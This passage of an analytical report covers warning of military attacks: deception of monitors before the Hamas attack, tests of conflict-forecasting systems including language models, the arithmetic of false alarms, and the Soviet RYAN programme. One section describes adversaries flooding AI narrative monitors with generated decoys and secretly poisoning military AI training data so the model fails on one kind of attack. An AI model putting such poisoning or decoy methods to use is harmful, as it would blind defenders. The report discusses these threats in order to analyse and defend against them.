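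Zitun reports that Hamas revived protests at the border in the month before the attack, and that the border was completely quiet for the last 24 hours. Intelligence officers did not flag this as suspicious. After weeks of unrest, a quiet day is slightly more informative than silence on a channel that seldom posts. But protests also stop because of bad weather or a deal, and one day is too short to tell which explanation is right.

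A change of tone has somewhat better support as a warning sign, but the direction varies. Japan sounded harsher before Pearl Harbor, and Egypt sounded milder before the 1973 war. An analyst who watches for only one kind of change will miss some attacks, but treating either change as a warning will raise many more alarms.

Israel may already hold the evidence researchers need to test properly whether silence warns of an attack. PBS's *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7* reports that Hamas came close to launching its offensive on three earlier occasions and postponed it for unknown reasons. If the same channels also went quiet before those three dates, and rarely did so at other times, silence would be a promising indicator. Nobody has published such a comparison. For now, an unexplained silence is a reason to check other evidence, particularly if the source normally publishes every day.

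### Preparing under the cover of routine

Some attackers aim their deception at whoever is monitoring them. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes making a fake radio call from a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, in January 2025, because the people there knew that Russian forces were listening. An adversary can target a narrative monitor in the same way, and can learn roughly what it measures from vendors' brochures.

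Hamas hid its preparations by making them look ordinary. Hanauer and Connell write that it encouraged demonstrations at the border so that a crowd there would seem routine when the attackers gathered. They cite the American warning analyst Cynthia Grabo's rule that the most successful deceptions reinforce what the enemy already believes. Israel assumed that Hamas was posturing, so every new drill had a harmless explanation.

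A baseline can mislead, as it did with the mobile phones that Hamas fighters used on the last night before the attack. From the evening of 5 October, Hamas members gradually activated 45 SIM cards, according to Michigan Public (2025). Agents of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, discounted this because a similar number had become active at the same time a year before. A surge score based on the previous year would have been close to zero. At 3.03 a.m. the agency still warned other security bodies that the activity, together with other signs, could indicate an offensive. It sent a team to the south that was far too small to stop the attack.

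The activity a year earlier may not have been harmless. If October 2022 was one of the three times Hamas nearly attacked, the agents were comparing a real attack with a postponed one. A baseline is useful only if the earlier period was quiet, and analysts may not know whether it was until years later.

Expecting deception did not protect Israel. Ynet reports that at a staff discussion in July 2022, a senior officer concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise only through deception. The officer ordered preparations based on Hamas's invasion plan, but nobody acted on the order.

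### False surges and decoys

An attacker can also stage a surge in activity, as Egypt did with its military exercises before the 1973 war. A wave of AI-generated threats online would cost far less than such exercises. The attacker might try to exhaust the defender with false alarms, draw attention to the wrong border, or provoke a mobilisation that makes the defender look like the aggressor. The defender's response could also cause a dangerous escalation.

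Decoys exploit analysts' limited time. Suppose a team can investigate ten alarms a day, and an operator creates 40 false stories that the software cannot distinguish from one real pretext. If the team picks ten of the 41 at random, it has about a 24 per cent chance of investigating the real one. Better software could rank the alarms, but the operator can test decoys against similar software before releasing them.

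A large number of decoys might reveal that an adversary was preparing something, but only if such numbers were unusual, and an operator could sustain them all year. Defenders do better to give more weight to evidence that is expensive to fake, such as fuel deliveries and field hospitals. An adversary can stage those too, but far less often.

### Corrupting the data

In *The Data Is the Target*, Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco (2026) warn that AI analysis of large amounts of data makes corrupting the data a possible military strategy. American forces already use an AI system for tasks that include choosing targets, and Russia, China and Israel are adopting their own. As commanders rely more on such systems, an adversary has more to gain from misleading them.

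A system that monitors narratives is especially vulnerable to deception because adversaries write much of the material it analyzes. They may be able to mislead it just by publishing more posts, without the access they would need to corrupt a secret database. An essay in War on the Rocks warns that American intelligence platforms could make recommendations based on "synthetic realities" if they draw on an internet full of generated material. The essay proposes using AI agents to sort real material from fake. Such agents may be necessary given the volume of material, but they would have to learn from the same unreliable sources, so someone would need to check their results against evidence collected in other ways.

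More serious tampering could affect the model itself. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* discusses how states might secretly corrupt the training data of each other's military AI so that a system learns to misclassify its inputs. The most damaging result for a warning system would be a model that works well in ordinary tests but fails to recognise one particular kind of attack preparation. The defender might discover the fault only during the attack. This danger is plausible, but there is no publicly documented case of an attacker doing this to a narrative monitor before a war.

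In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned that simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*). He said his own staff had played pranks with AI, and that outsiders probably could not have told the fakes from real material. He also expected AI agents to attack the American government's data, and said the government was working to protect it.

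The headline links deception to a large conflict indirectly. Bradley argued that doubt about what is true makes it harder for the United States to unite people against an attack, whether to deter it or resist it. An adversary could then benefit without corrupting any data, because officials who know that convincing fakes exist may reject a genuine warning.

The same article quotes a former State Department intelligence official who said the United States had closed or weakened the offices that tracked foreign influence and was "largely flying blind". The official spoke anonymously and was criticising the current administration. But Israel made a similar choice when it closed Hatzav less than two years before the Hamas attack.

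## Forecasting systems tested against real attacks, and how often an alarm would be right

A government can judge a warning system only if it has a record of when the system raised an alarm, when it didn't, and what happened next. Nobody has published such a record for a narrative monitor used to warn of attacks by states. But researchers have tested other forecasting systems against thousands of violent events, mostly in insurgencies and civil wars, and the results give some idea of what a narrative monitor could achieve.

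### Predicting Taliban attacks

In 2019 American forces in Afghanistan were shrinking and losing their ability to collect intelligence on the Taliban. Intelligence officers worked with private firms to build Raven Sentry, an AI system that forecast insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres. Thomas Spahr, a US Army colonel, described the system in 2024 in Parameters, the journal of the US Army War College.

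Raven Sentry's developers trained it on past attacks, including some from the Soviet occupation of the 1980s, because insurgents had kept returning to the same places at the same time of year. The system combined this history with news reports, social media posts, commercial satellite images, the calendar and the weather. Attacks were more likely, for example, when it was dry, the moon was dim and the temperature was above 4°C.

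Spahr reported that Raven Sentry was 70 per cent accurate by October 2020. According to The Economist, this figure applied to the strongest alerts, so when the system put the chance of an attack at 80 to 90 per cent, an attack followed about 70 per cent of the time. That is high precision, although the system was somewhat overconfident. The figure doesn't show what share of attacks the system detected, because a system that issues only its safest alerts can be right most of the time and still miss most attacks. It also doesn't show how much the social media posts contributed, which matters most for narrative monitoring. Spahr thought the system was about as good as human analysts and much faster. The project ended when American forces left in 2021.

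### Forecasts from newspapers

In *Early warning signals for war in the news*, Chadefaux (2014) built a weekly index of tension from a century of newspaper articles and tested it on all recorded wars since 1900, within and between countries. Conflict-related news rose sharply before wars began. Using only information available at the time, Chadefaux could predict a war within the next few months with "up to 85%" confidence. The index improved forecasts more than a year before wars between states and six months before civil wars.

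According to a conference abstract by Chadefaux, the index forecast over 70 per cent of large wars, with false alarms in 16 per cent of observations. The share of its alarms that were right depends on how many observations came shortly before a war. If 2 per cent did (an invented figure), then in every 100 observations the index would raise 1.4 correct alarms and 16 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve would be right.

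This newspaper index is some of the best evidence that what people write changes before wars, and it covers a far longer period than any study of online narratives. But journalists report troop movements, failed talks and their own fears as well as leaders' threats, so the index can't show whether propaganda alone would have given the same warning.

In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) tried to forecast whether a country at peace would have any deaths from armed conflict in the next month. They sorted more than four million articles about over 190 countries into 30 topics, such as terrorism, trade and religion. Their model used each topic's share of a country's news and the time since the country's last conflict deaths. They retrained the model for every month from February 2005 to August 2020, using only earlier data.

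The main score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen month before an outbreak above a randomly chosen month before continued peace. Guessing would score 0.5. The full model scored 0.92, and so did a model that used only the time since earlier deaths. Almost 90 per cent of outbreaks came within two years of the previous conflict, so the full model's other data added little to its score.

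The "hard problem" in the title concerns countries with at least ten years of peace, where violence breaks out in about 0.2 per cent of months. For these countries, predictions based on conflict history scored 0.53, barely better than guessing, while those based on news text scored 0.79. Part of the useful information in the news came from topics that received less coverage before an outbreak, such as trade and the economy, which a monitor that counts only hostile stories would miss. But at a score of 0.79, a threshold low enough to catch half of the outbreaks would also flag roughly 13 per cent of quiet months, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be right.

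One of the five news sources was BBC Monitoring, whose staff translate foreign broadcasts and newspapers, including state media. The model's input therefore included some government messaging, but it was mixed in with all the other news.

The model rated Lesotho as high-risk in 2014, during a political crisis that included gunfire and an alleged coup attempt, but the database Mueller and Rauh used as their reference recorded no outbreak. The model missed the outbreak in Belarus in August 2020. Its risk estimates for Tunisia and Cameroon were high for a long time before violence began, which made them poor forecasts for the coming month but might have made them useful as strategic warnings.

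### Forecasting nothing, correctly

Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which forecasts monthly deaths in fighting that involves a government. Most cases are civil wars. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which 13 teams made forecasts 3 to 14 months ahead. No one died in such fighting in 87 per cent of country-months. When Africa and the Middle East were divided into squares about 55 kilometres wide, there were no deaths in 99 per cent of square-months.

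With so many zeros in the data, a forecaster can do well by predicting no change. In an earlier VIEWS contest to forecast changes in the number of deaths, most models did worse than a forecast of no change, and even the sophisticated ones failed to predict outbreaks in peaceful places. The organisers of the new contest therefore asked for the probabilities of many outcomes instead of a single number. An average of 1.2 deaths could mean a 60 per cent chance of two deaths or a 1 per cent chance of 120, and a government would want to know if it faced the second.

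Models can also rely too heavily on the recent past. According to *The geometry of conflict* (2026), VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares along the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023, but only seven squares had that many. The forecast looked much like a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. This is one example, from a paper that presents a competing method.

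### Language models as forecasters

Language models can read news in many languages, so they could in principle weigh propaganda together with other information. Researchers have tested them mainly on civil wars, and most of the models tested are now old.

*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 could predict if violence in five countries would escalate, ease, remain stable or be absent in the coming month. When given summaries of recent news and weekly death counts, GPT-4 scored better for Israel and Sudan, worse for Somalia and the same for Ethiopia. The scores were weak in all five countries.

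Two later studies used a score called F1, which combines precision and the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, compared forecasts of whether deaths would rise more than 30 per cent above their recent level, using 660 monthly cases in 22 countries. Given only the country and the dates, GPT-4o scored 0.333 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.374. Predicting escalation every time would also have scored 0.333. A simple statistical model that used recent violence, but not the country's name, scored 0.402.

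GPT-4o never predicted escalation in Belarus, Iran, Israel or Poland, the four countries with the most news coverage per violent event. It therefore missed all five escalations there, including the one in Israel in October 2023. The statistical model caught all five, with 17 false alarms. It may just have flagged months when the recent level of deaths was low, because even a modest number of deaths after a quiet month counts as an escalation. Its correct alarm for Israel therefore doesn't show that it could forecast the Hamas attack. When Nemkova gave the language models three months of event counts, their overall scores fell to 0.168 and 0.252.

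In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) gave Llama-3.3 much more material, including 60 days of conflict data and the forecasts of other models. They tested its forecasts for the following fortnight on 310 cases in five countries. When the model had to name the kind of uncertainty it faced and then take a different corrective step for each kind, the score rose from 0.278 to 0.379 and the detection rate rose from 39 to 68 per cent.

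The improvement is less impressive when the forecasts are treated as warnings. The published scores imply that the best version raised false alarms in about half of the cases without an escalation. About 26 per cent of its alarms were correct, compared with the 21 per cent of all cases that escalated. Always predicting escalation would have scored 0.347, better than every version except the best.

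Newer models did better in a single, closely watched crisis. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on news from the weeks before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The models put the chance of American strikes at 75 to 90 per cent. By then the United States had assembled a huge force nearby, and the press had quoted a 90 per cent estimate, which the models may partly have repeated. Three of the five also gave at least a 60 per cent chance that Washington would put sanctions or diplomacy first, which is hard to reconcile with their forecasts of strikes.

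Some news from after the cut-off date also leaked through to the models. Asked whether Iran would retaliate, one model cited Iranian missile strikes that had already taken place. The test cannot measure a false-alarm rate, because it covered only one crisis, which ended in war. Measuring that rate would require the models to forecast crises that ended peacefully, without knowing the outcome.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) is a broader test, but few of its questions are about war. It used 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket and gave the models no news. Scores are the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. On questions settled after June 2025, four Claude models scored 0.183 to 0.192, while forecasting the average rate for every question scored 0.216. At least one model's training data ran past that date, so it could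 have seen some answers. On the 34 questions about geopolitics, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, but with so few questions, this is weak evidence of which model forecasts better.

The strongest models now in use are newer than any of these and can search for evidence themselves, so they may well forecast better. The table compares the main systems and studies.

| System or study | Target | Inputs | Lead time | Result |
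|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven Sentry | Insurgent attacks on Afghan district and provincial centres | Past attacks, weather, calendar, news, social media, satellite images | Days | About 70 per cent of the strongest alerts were right |
| Chadefaux | Wars since 1900 | Newspaper articles | Months, up to a year | Over 70 per cent of large wars, with false alarms in 16 per cent of observations |
| Mueller and Rauh | Any conflict death in a country at peace | News topics and conflict history | One month | Ranking score of 0.92, or 0.79 after ten years of peace |
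| VIEWS contests, described by Hegre and colleagues | Deaths in fighting that involves a government | About 100 measures for each country, including past conflict | 3 to 14 months in the latest contest | Most models lost to "no change" in the earlier contest |
| Nemkova | Rise in deaths | Country and dates | 30 days | F1 of 0.333 and 0.374 |
| Nemkova and Indukuri | Rise in deaths | Conflict data, economic data, other forecasts | 14 days | F1 of 0.278 to 0.379 |
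| Li and colleagues | American strikes on Iran | News articles | One day | 75 to 90 per cent chance, in one case |

### From insurgents to states

None of these tests used influence campaigns as a separate input. The People's Daily study used official threats, but it did not test its model on days left out of the data used to build it. So no published study measures how much a forecast that already uses news and past violence would gain from tracking influence campaigns as well.

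Success in forecasting local violence may not carry over to attacks by states. Taliban attacks were frequent, so Raven Sentry's developers could compare alerts with events every week and correct the system. Many local commanders made similar decisions under the same limits of weather and terrain. When one state attacks another, a few people make a decision they may never repeat. They can change the date, and they may know how the other side is watching them.

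Recent violence was the best predictor in the tests, but it is missing before many of the attacks that governments most want to foresee. It could help forecast an attack between India and Pakistan, which have fought repeatedly, but could do little to forecast one between China and Taiwan.

Few researchers have tried to forecast conflict between states, which *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) describes as "notoriously hard to predict". One attempt, *Catching the trigger including automated event data in interstate conflict prediction*, covers pairs of states month by month from 1995 to 2014. Of its 279 measures, 268 are monthly counts of news events. It forecasts militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. Even under this broad definition, disputes were so rare that the modellers discarded many peaceful months to balance the data.

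### How often an alarm would be right

Bayes' rule gives the chance of an attack once an alarm has sounded. Multiply the base rate by the detection rate to get the share of all cases that produce correct alarms. Then multiply the share of cases without an attack by the false-alarm rate to get the share that produce false alarms. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms gives the precision. With A for an attack and W for a warning:

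P(A | W) = P(W | A) × P(A) / [P(W | A) × P(A) + P(W | no A) × P(no A)]

P(A | W) is the precision, P(A) the base rate, P(W | A) the detection rate and P(W | no A) the false-alarm rate.

In a hypothetical example, a monitor checks fifty hostile pairs of states once a month, and one of the 600 pair-months in a year contains an attack. The monitor detects 80 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of pair-months without one, which would be excellent by the standards of the tests above. On average, it correctly flags 0.8 attacks a year and raises 599 × 0.05, or about 30, false alarms. The share of its alarms that are correct is therefore 0.8 / 30.75, or about 2.6 per cent.

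The alarm is still informative. The chance of an attack in any given pair-month is 1 in 600, or 0.17 per cent, and it is almost 16 times higher when the alarm sounds. But about 38 of every 39 alarms would be false. The next table shows the effect of changing one thing about the monitor at a time.

| Version of the monitor | False alarms a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 2.6 per cent |
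| Detects every attack | 30 | 3.2 per cent |
| False-alarm rate of 1 per cent | 6 | 12 per cent |
| False-alarm rate of 0.13 per cent | 0.8 | 50 per cent |
| Checks every week, with the same rates per check | 130 | 0.6 per cent |

Detecting more attacks hardly increases the share of alarms that are right, because attacks are so rare. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.13 per cent, or one false alarm every 62 years for each pair of states.

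Better software alone cannot achieve this, because hostile governments run real campaigns without attacking far more often than the required false-alarm rate allows. Suppose a perfect detector of China's official threats had raised one monthly alarm in each of the four Taiwan crises between 1991 and 2004, none of which led to an attack. Its false-alarm rate for China and Taiwan would have been 4 out of 168 months, or 2.4 per cent, about 18 times too high. Taiwan is an unusually tense case, but it is the kind governments want to monitor.

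The arithmetic also shows why testers must put back any peaceful months they removed for training. If attacks made up half of the test cases, the original monitor would have a precision of 0.8 / 0.85, or 94 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent in use.

### The same alarm in a crisis

Analysts usually interpret an alarm alongside other evidence. Suppose troops are massing near a border, and analysts already put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent. In 100 such crises there would be 10 attacks, and the monitor would flag 8. It would also raise false alarms in 5 per cent of the other 90 crises, or 4.5. The chance of an attack after an alarm would be 8 / 12.5, or 64 per cent.

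The argument for narrative monitoring is strongest in a crisis, when an alarm that is nearly worthless as a routine check on fifty pairs of states could change a government's mind. If the monitor raised no alarm, however, the same calculation would reduce the chance of attack from 10 to 2.3 per cent, which would be dangerously reassuring if the attacker had deliberately kept quiet.

The figure of 64 per cent is also based on the assumption that a false alarm is no more likely in a crisis than in an ordinary month. That is doubtful if the surge and the troop movements have the same cause. A government that holds a large exercise to frighten its neighbour will move troops and publish threats together, as Russia did in the spring of 2021. If 40 per cent of the 90 crises without an attack produced a surge, there would be 36 false alarms, and the chance of an attack after an alarm would be 8 /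 44, or 18 per cent. If surges were equally common in crises with and without an attack, the alarm would add no information and the chance would remain at 10 per cent.

Analysts who use a monitor in a crisis therefore need its false-alarm rate from earlier crises. The rate from quiet months will usually understate the rate in a crisis. Crises are much rarer than quiet months, so the crisis rate is harder to measure.

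### Four attacks out of five

Suppose a vendor's monitor flagged four of the last five attacks. That suggests a detection rate of 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval). A monitor that detects 28 per cent of attacks would catch at least four out of five about 2.5 per cent of the time, and one that detects just over 99 per cent would miss at least one out of five about as often.

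A tester would need about 60 attacks to measure a detection rate of 80 per cent to within roughly 10 percentage points. At one attack a year, that would take 60 years, and the software, the platforms and the governments would all change in that time. Testers can gather cases faster by including older wars, as Chadefaux did, but Telegram posts are not directly comparable with newspapers from 1914.

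False-alarm rates are easier to measure because quiet months are plentiful, but to be reasonably sure of a rate below 0.13 per cent, testers would still need about 2,250 quiet pair-months without a single false alarm. Watching fifty pairs would provide that many in just under four years if the pairs were independent, but they aren't, because one crisis can involve several pairs and one change to a platform can affect all of them.

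Testers can also unintentionally inflate a system's score by choosing the threshold after seeing which one works best, or by deciding afterwards how soon an attack must follow an alarm. A language model's score may also be too high if its training data included reports of the attack. The safest method is to publish forecasts before the events, with fixed definitions and deadlines, as the VIEWS contest did for the year from July 2024.

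An alarm that helps to prevent an attack will look false afterwards, so a good system may appear less accurate than it is. Some Israelis believed the alert in the spring of 1973 was such a case. A system's past performance also stops being a guide to its future performance once an adversary adapts to the monitoring.

### What a weak alarm can justify

An alarm can be worth acting on even if it is probably false. The cost rule is to act when

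p × L > C

where p is the chance of an attack, L is the loss that acting would avoid if the attack came, and C is the cost of acting. L is usually much smaller than the total damage of a war, because most precautions prevent only part of it. Dividing C by L gives the lowest chance of attack that justifies a step. At 2.6 per cent, a step must avoid a loss more than about 38 times its cost.

Mueller and Rauh applied the same reasoning to conflict prevention. They assumed that an outbreak costs $100 billion and an intervention $1 billion, and that one intervention in four succeeds. Intervening before an outbreak would then avoid an average loss of $25 billion, so the rule justifies intervening when the risk is above 4 per cent. When they tested this on their model's past forecasts, the threshold with the lowest total cost was 4.7 per cent. Only 16 per cent of the interventions would have come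 before an outbreak, but the policy would still have saved money. If only one intervention in twenty succeeded, the threshold would rise to about 20 per cent.

The figures in the next table are invented, but they show how the rule separates precautions against a military attack.

| Step | Cost | Loss avoided if the attack comes | Chance needed | Justified at 2.6 per cent? | Justified at 64 per cent? |
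|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra analysts and satellite images | $1 million | $100 million | 1 per cent | Yes | Yes |
| Dispersing aircraft to other bases | $20 million | $1 billion | 2 per cent | Yes | Yes |
| Calling up some reservists | $500 million | $5 billion | 10 per cent | No | Yes |
| Full mobilisation | $4 billion | $10 billion | 40 per cent | No | Yes |

The monitor in the example raises about 31 alarms a year. Ordering extra images every time would cost $31 million and avoid an average of $80 million in losses. Calling up reservists every time would cost over $15 billion to avoid an average of $4 billion. Repeated false alarms would also lead people to take later ones less seriously, and a visible mobilisation might provoke the attack.

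When an alarm implies a 2.6 per cent chance of attack, the most useful response is often to look for a different kind of evidence, such as fuel deliveries or field hospitals near the border. Suppose this second check has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the monitor, and its errors are independent of the monitor's. If it also indicates an attack, the chance rises to about 30 per cent, enough to justify calling up some of the reservists. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent, and the aircraft can return to their usual bases.

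## Operation RYAN and the danger that an alarm system provokes war

The cost rule leaves out the risk that an adversary will see the precaution and start preparing for war as well. During the 1980s, the Soviet Union tried to foresee a Western nuclear attack through Operation RYAN, in which its intelligence services reported on a long list of indicators, including Western propaganda. No Western government was planning such an attack, so the programme could only produce false warnings. Historians still disagree about how much danger it caused.

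### What Soviet officers looked for

According to the Nuclear Museum, Yuri Andropov, who then headed the Soviet security service, the KGB, announced the programme at a secret meeting in May 1981. He told officials that President Ronald Reagan's administration was preparing for a possible first strike. The name RYAN came from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), traces the fear partly to Germany's surprise invasion of 1941, which the most senior Soviet commanders of the 1980s had lived through.

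The KGB sent preliminary instructions and a list of indicators to some of its foreign offices in February 1983. A later KGB catalogue, *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), covers politics, the armed forces, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Some of the indicators would have been strong evidence of preparations for an attack, such as American crews taking nuclear bombs out of storage and loading them onto aircraft that were not normally on alert. Many others had ordinary explanations, and the second column of the table suggests some.

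| Indicator in the 1984 catalogue | Possible ordinary explanation |
|---|---|
| Many official cars parked at the White House | A budget dispute |
| Former presidents arriving in Washington | A state funeral |
| Officials leaving a dinner early and unexpectedly | A crisis somewhere else |
| A mass campaign for blood donors | A shortage of blood |
| Mass slaughter of livestock and storage of the meat | A drought |
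| The largest museums closing | Repairs |

The catalogue treated some ordinary explanations as possible disguises. According to its entries, museums might close "under the pretext of repair work", and troops might assemble under the pretext of an exercise. An officer who learned that a museum really was closed for repairs could still have reported the closure. The catalogue listed only signs that the West was preparing, with no signs that would count as evidence against it.

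### Propaganda as an indicator

The list included changes in Western propaganda. One entry was a "significant increase in anti-Soviet propaganda" and the unleashing of "a war hysteria". Another was press and broadcast statements that Soviet policy had become more aggressive and that the West had to respond. A third covered efforts by the American "propaganda apparatus" to stir up chauvinism at home and in allied countries. The list also treated it as suspicious if the president and the secretary of state met journalists less often.

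These entries were a small part of the programme, which had 292 indicators once the KGB settled the list in 1986. The entries also let a hostile newspaper column count the same as a hostile speech by a minister, although Western governments did not control their newspapers.

The best account of how officers used the list is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015. The board found that in early 1984 Moscow told the KGB's London office to watch for government efforts to build up anti-Soviet feeling. In January of that year Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told his officers that American talk of surviving a nuclear war was "psychological preparation of the population for nuclear war".

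Kryuchkov reasoned that a government planning a war needs a public willing to accept it, and modern narrative monitoring rests on the same reasoning. But a government that fears attack also warns its people and asks them to prepare. The catalogue gave officers no way to tell these cases apart. Both the catalogue and Kryuchkov's speech date from after the NATO exercise of November 1983, so neither shows that officers were watching propaganda during it.

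### A score of 45 out of 100

The KGB also had a computer model that compared Soviet and American power. The Advisory Board reported that the KGB put it into service in 1979 and that it combined 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data. About 200 employees entered new figures. The model scored Soviet power relative to American power, which was set at 100. Its operators thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60 and have a comfortable margin at 70. They regarded 40 as the critical threshold. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

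The model measured strength, and the KGB inferred intentions from it by assuming that the United States might attack if it were decisively superior. But a country can be much weaker than its rival for decades without being attacked. The model's inputs were reportedly based on factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War, so a stagnating Soviet economy could lower the score and make a nuclear strike look more likely even if nothing had changed in Washington.

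A partly censored passage of the review mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. The board found no evidence that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, had made contingency plans based on the model, and did not know how much the model influenced the leaders. The board suspected that the leaders found the score persuasive because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

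Miles describes a much less impressive programme. In 1983 the KGB housed RYAN in a research institute and regularly called it a "problem" to be solved. Officials were still arguing about which indicators to include and how to weigh them. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, later called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time". The two accounts may partly describe different things, since the KGB could have had a working model of national strength long before it had a reliable way to combine its officers' reports. It is unclear how many of those reports entered the calculation.

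### How headquarters confirmed its own fears

The reporting system could produce alarming evidence even without a computer. Headquarters asked for signs of war preparations, officers abroad sent whatever fitted the request, and headquarters took the reports as confirmation and asked for more. The Advisory Board called this a "self-reinforcing cycle".

In March 1984, for example, the London office sent Moscow a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. The information came from a British newspaper. A junior officer sent another urgent message that month after listening to the BBC. The office also reported a local blood donor campaign because blood drives were on the list, and headquarters praised the report as especially interesting.

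Most of the London officers had become sceptical by then. They often missed their compulsory fortnightly reports, and Moscow had to remind them, but they still sent what they could find. Their superiors would have been better informed if the officers had written that they saw no sign of an attack and thought the exercise pointless. But the system rewarded officers for finding indicators, so their doubts did not reach their superiors.

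Removing the source from a report makes the problem worse. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000, and a certain kind of news story is twice as likely to appear before an attack as at other times. One such story should raise the estimate to about 0.2 per cent. If five offices send the same story without saying where they got it, an analyst who treats the reports as independent doubles the odds five times, multiplying them by 32. The estimate rises to about 3.1 per cent, although the four extra reports add no information.

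By August 1984 the KGB recognised part of the danger. Wolf (1984), in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, recorded the KGB general Lev Shapkin warning against being deceived by a large number of indicators. Shapkin wanted the list of indicators to include only steps an attacker could not avoid. The KGB had also decided to send its field units assignments based on the list rather than the full list, partly for secrecy and partly to avoid "boilerplate language" in reports. This could stop officers from copying the list's wording back to Moscow, but they would still know what Moscow was looking for.

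The programme kept growing. In July 1984 the KGB set up a new division to run it and set aside 300 posts for RYAN across the service. According to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, summaries of monthly reports survive from as late as April 1989. One of them, the KGB's *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1987), recorded that year's NATO nuclear exercise.

### Able Archer 83

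Staff at NATO headquarters held that exercise, Able Archer, every year to practise the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the 1983 script, Soviet forces invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO turned to nuclear strikes when it could not stop them. The exercise ran from 7 to 11 November, at a tense time. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Western Europe.

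Some parts of the exercise were new, including the procedures for releasing weapons and the transfer of command to an alternate war headquarters (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015, *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*). The wider series of exercises that autumn also included an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers on 170 flights that kept radio silence. The Advisory Board learned that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

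Soviet forces reacted more strongly than in earlier years. The Advisory Board reported that these forces flew more than 36 intelligence missions and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would deliver them. They suspended almost all other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. On 8 or 9 November, Moscow asked KGB offices in Western Europe to report on an increased alert at American bases and to look for signs of an attack.

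Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots was then in charge of intelligence for the American air forces in Europe. When he learned of the Soviet alert, he recommended against raising American readiness. The Advisory Board later called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him that Soviet leaders might be genuinely afraid.

### How near was war?

The Advisory Board reviewed hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. It had "little doubt" that Able Archer had worried the Soviets, and thought some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. In the board's view, the United States "may have inadvertently placed" relations on "a hair trigger". But the board admitted the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge, and that American intelligence had seen no large-scale mobilisation.

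The board was most critical of the official American estimates of 1984, which confidently concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. American analysts had dismissed Soviet public warnings of war as propaganda, but the board thought the warnings probably matched what senior officials were saying in secret. If so, the warnings were useful evidence of Soviet fears, and the analysts misread them because they expected intimidation.

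Miles accepts that relations were bad but argues that Able Archer did not bring the superpowers close to war. He relies on records from former members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. East German officers knew the outline of the exercise beforehand, and they stressed in their report that the script did not reflect NATO's real assessment of the world. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote barely more than a page about Able Archer. The Politburo discussed only domestic matters at its first meeting after the exercise, on 15 November.

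Much of the evidence for a near miss comes from one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. Miles notes that nobody has found the telegram Gordievsky described, and that former KGB colleagues in Washington did not remember it. Several senior Soviet officers later said they had never expected an attack. They had reason to play down any panic, but Gordievsky also had reason to make his information sound important.

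The timing of the alert is one of Miles's best arguments. He says it ended on 9 November, the day the exercise script moved to nuclear weapons. Leaders who feared that the exercise was cover for a real strike would hardly have ended the alert then. According to the American review, the suspension of flights lasted until the 10th, which fits his argument less well, but in both accounts the alert was over by the 11th.

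Other historians are still divided. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, agrees with Miles that RYAN was not in operation during Able Archer, and concludes that there was no nuclear crisis. The National Security Archive (2018), an American research group, published Soviet documents that it says show that concern about war reached the Politburo and the General Staff that autumn. History News Network lists an article in Pravda on 19 November in which the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, acknowledged that it was difficult to tell a NATO exercise from an attack. His statement could have been an honest admission or an attempt to turn Western opinion against the exercises.

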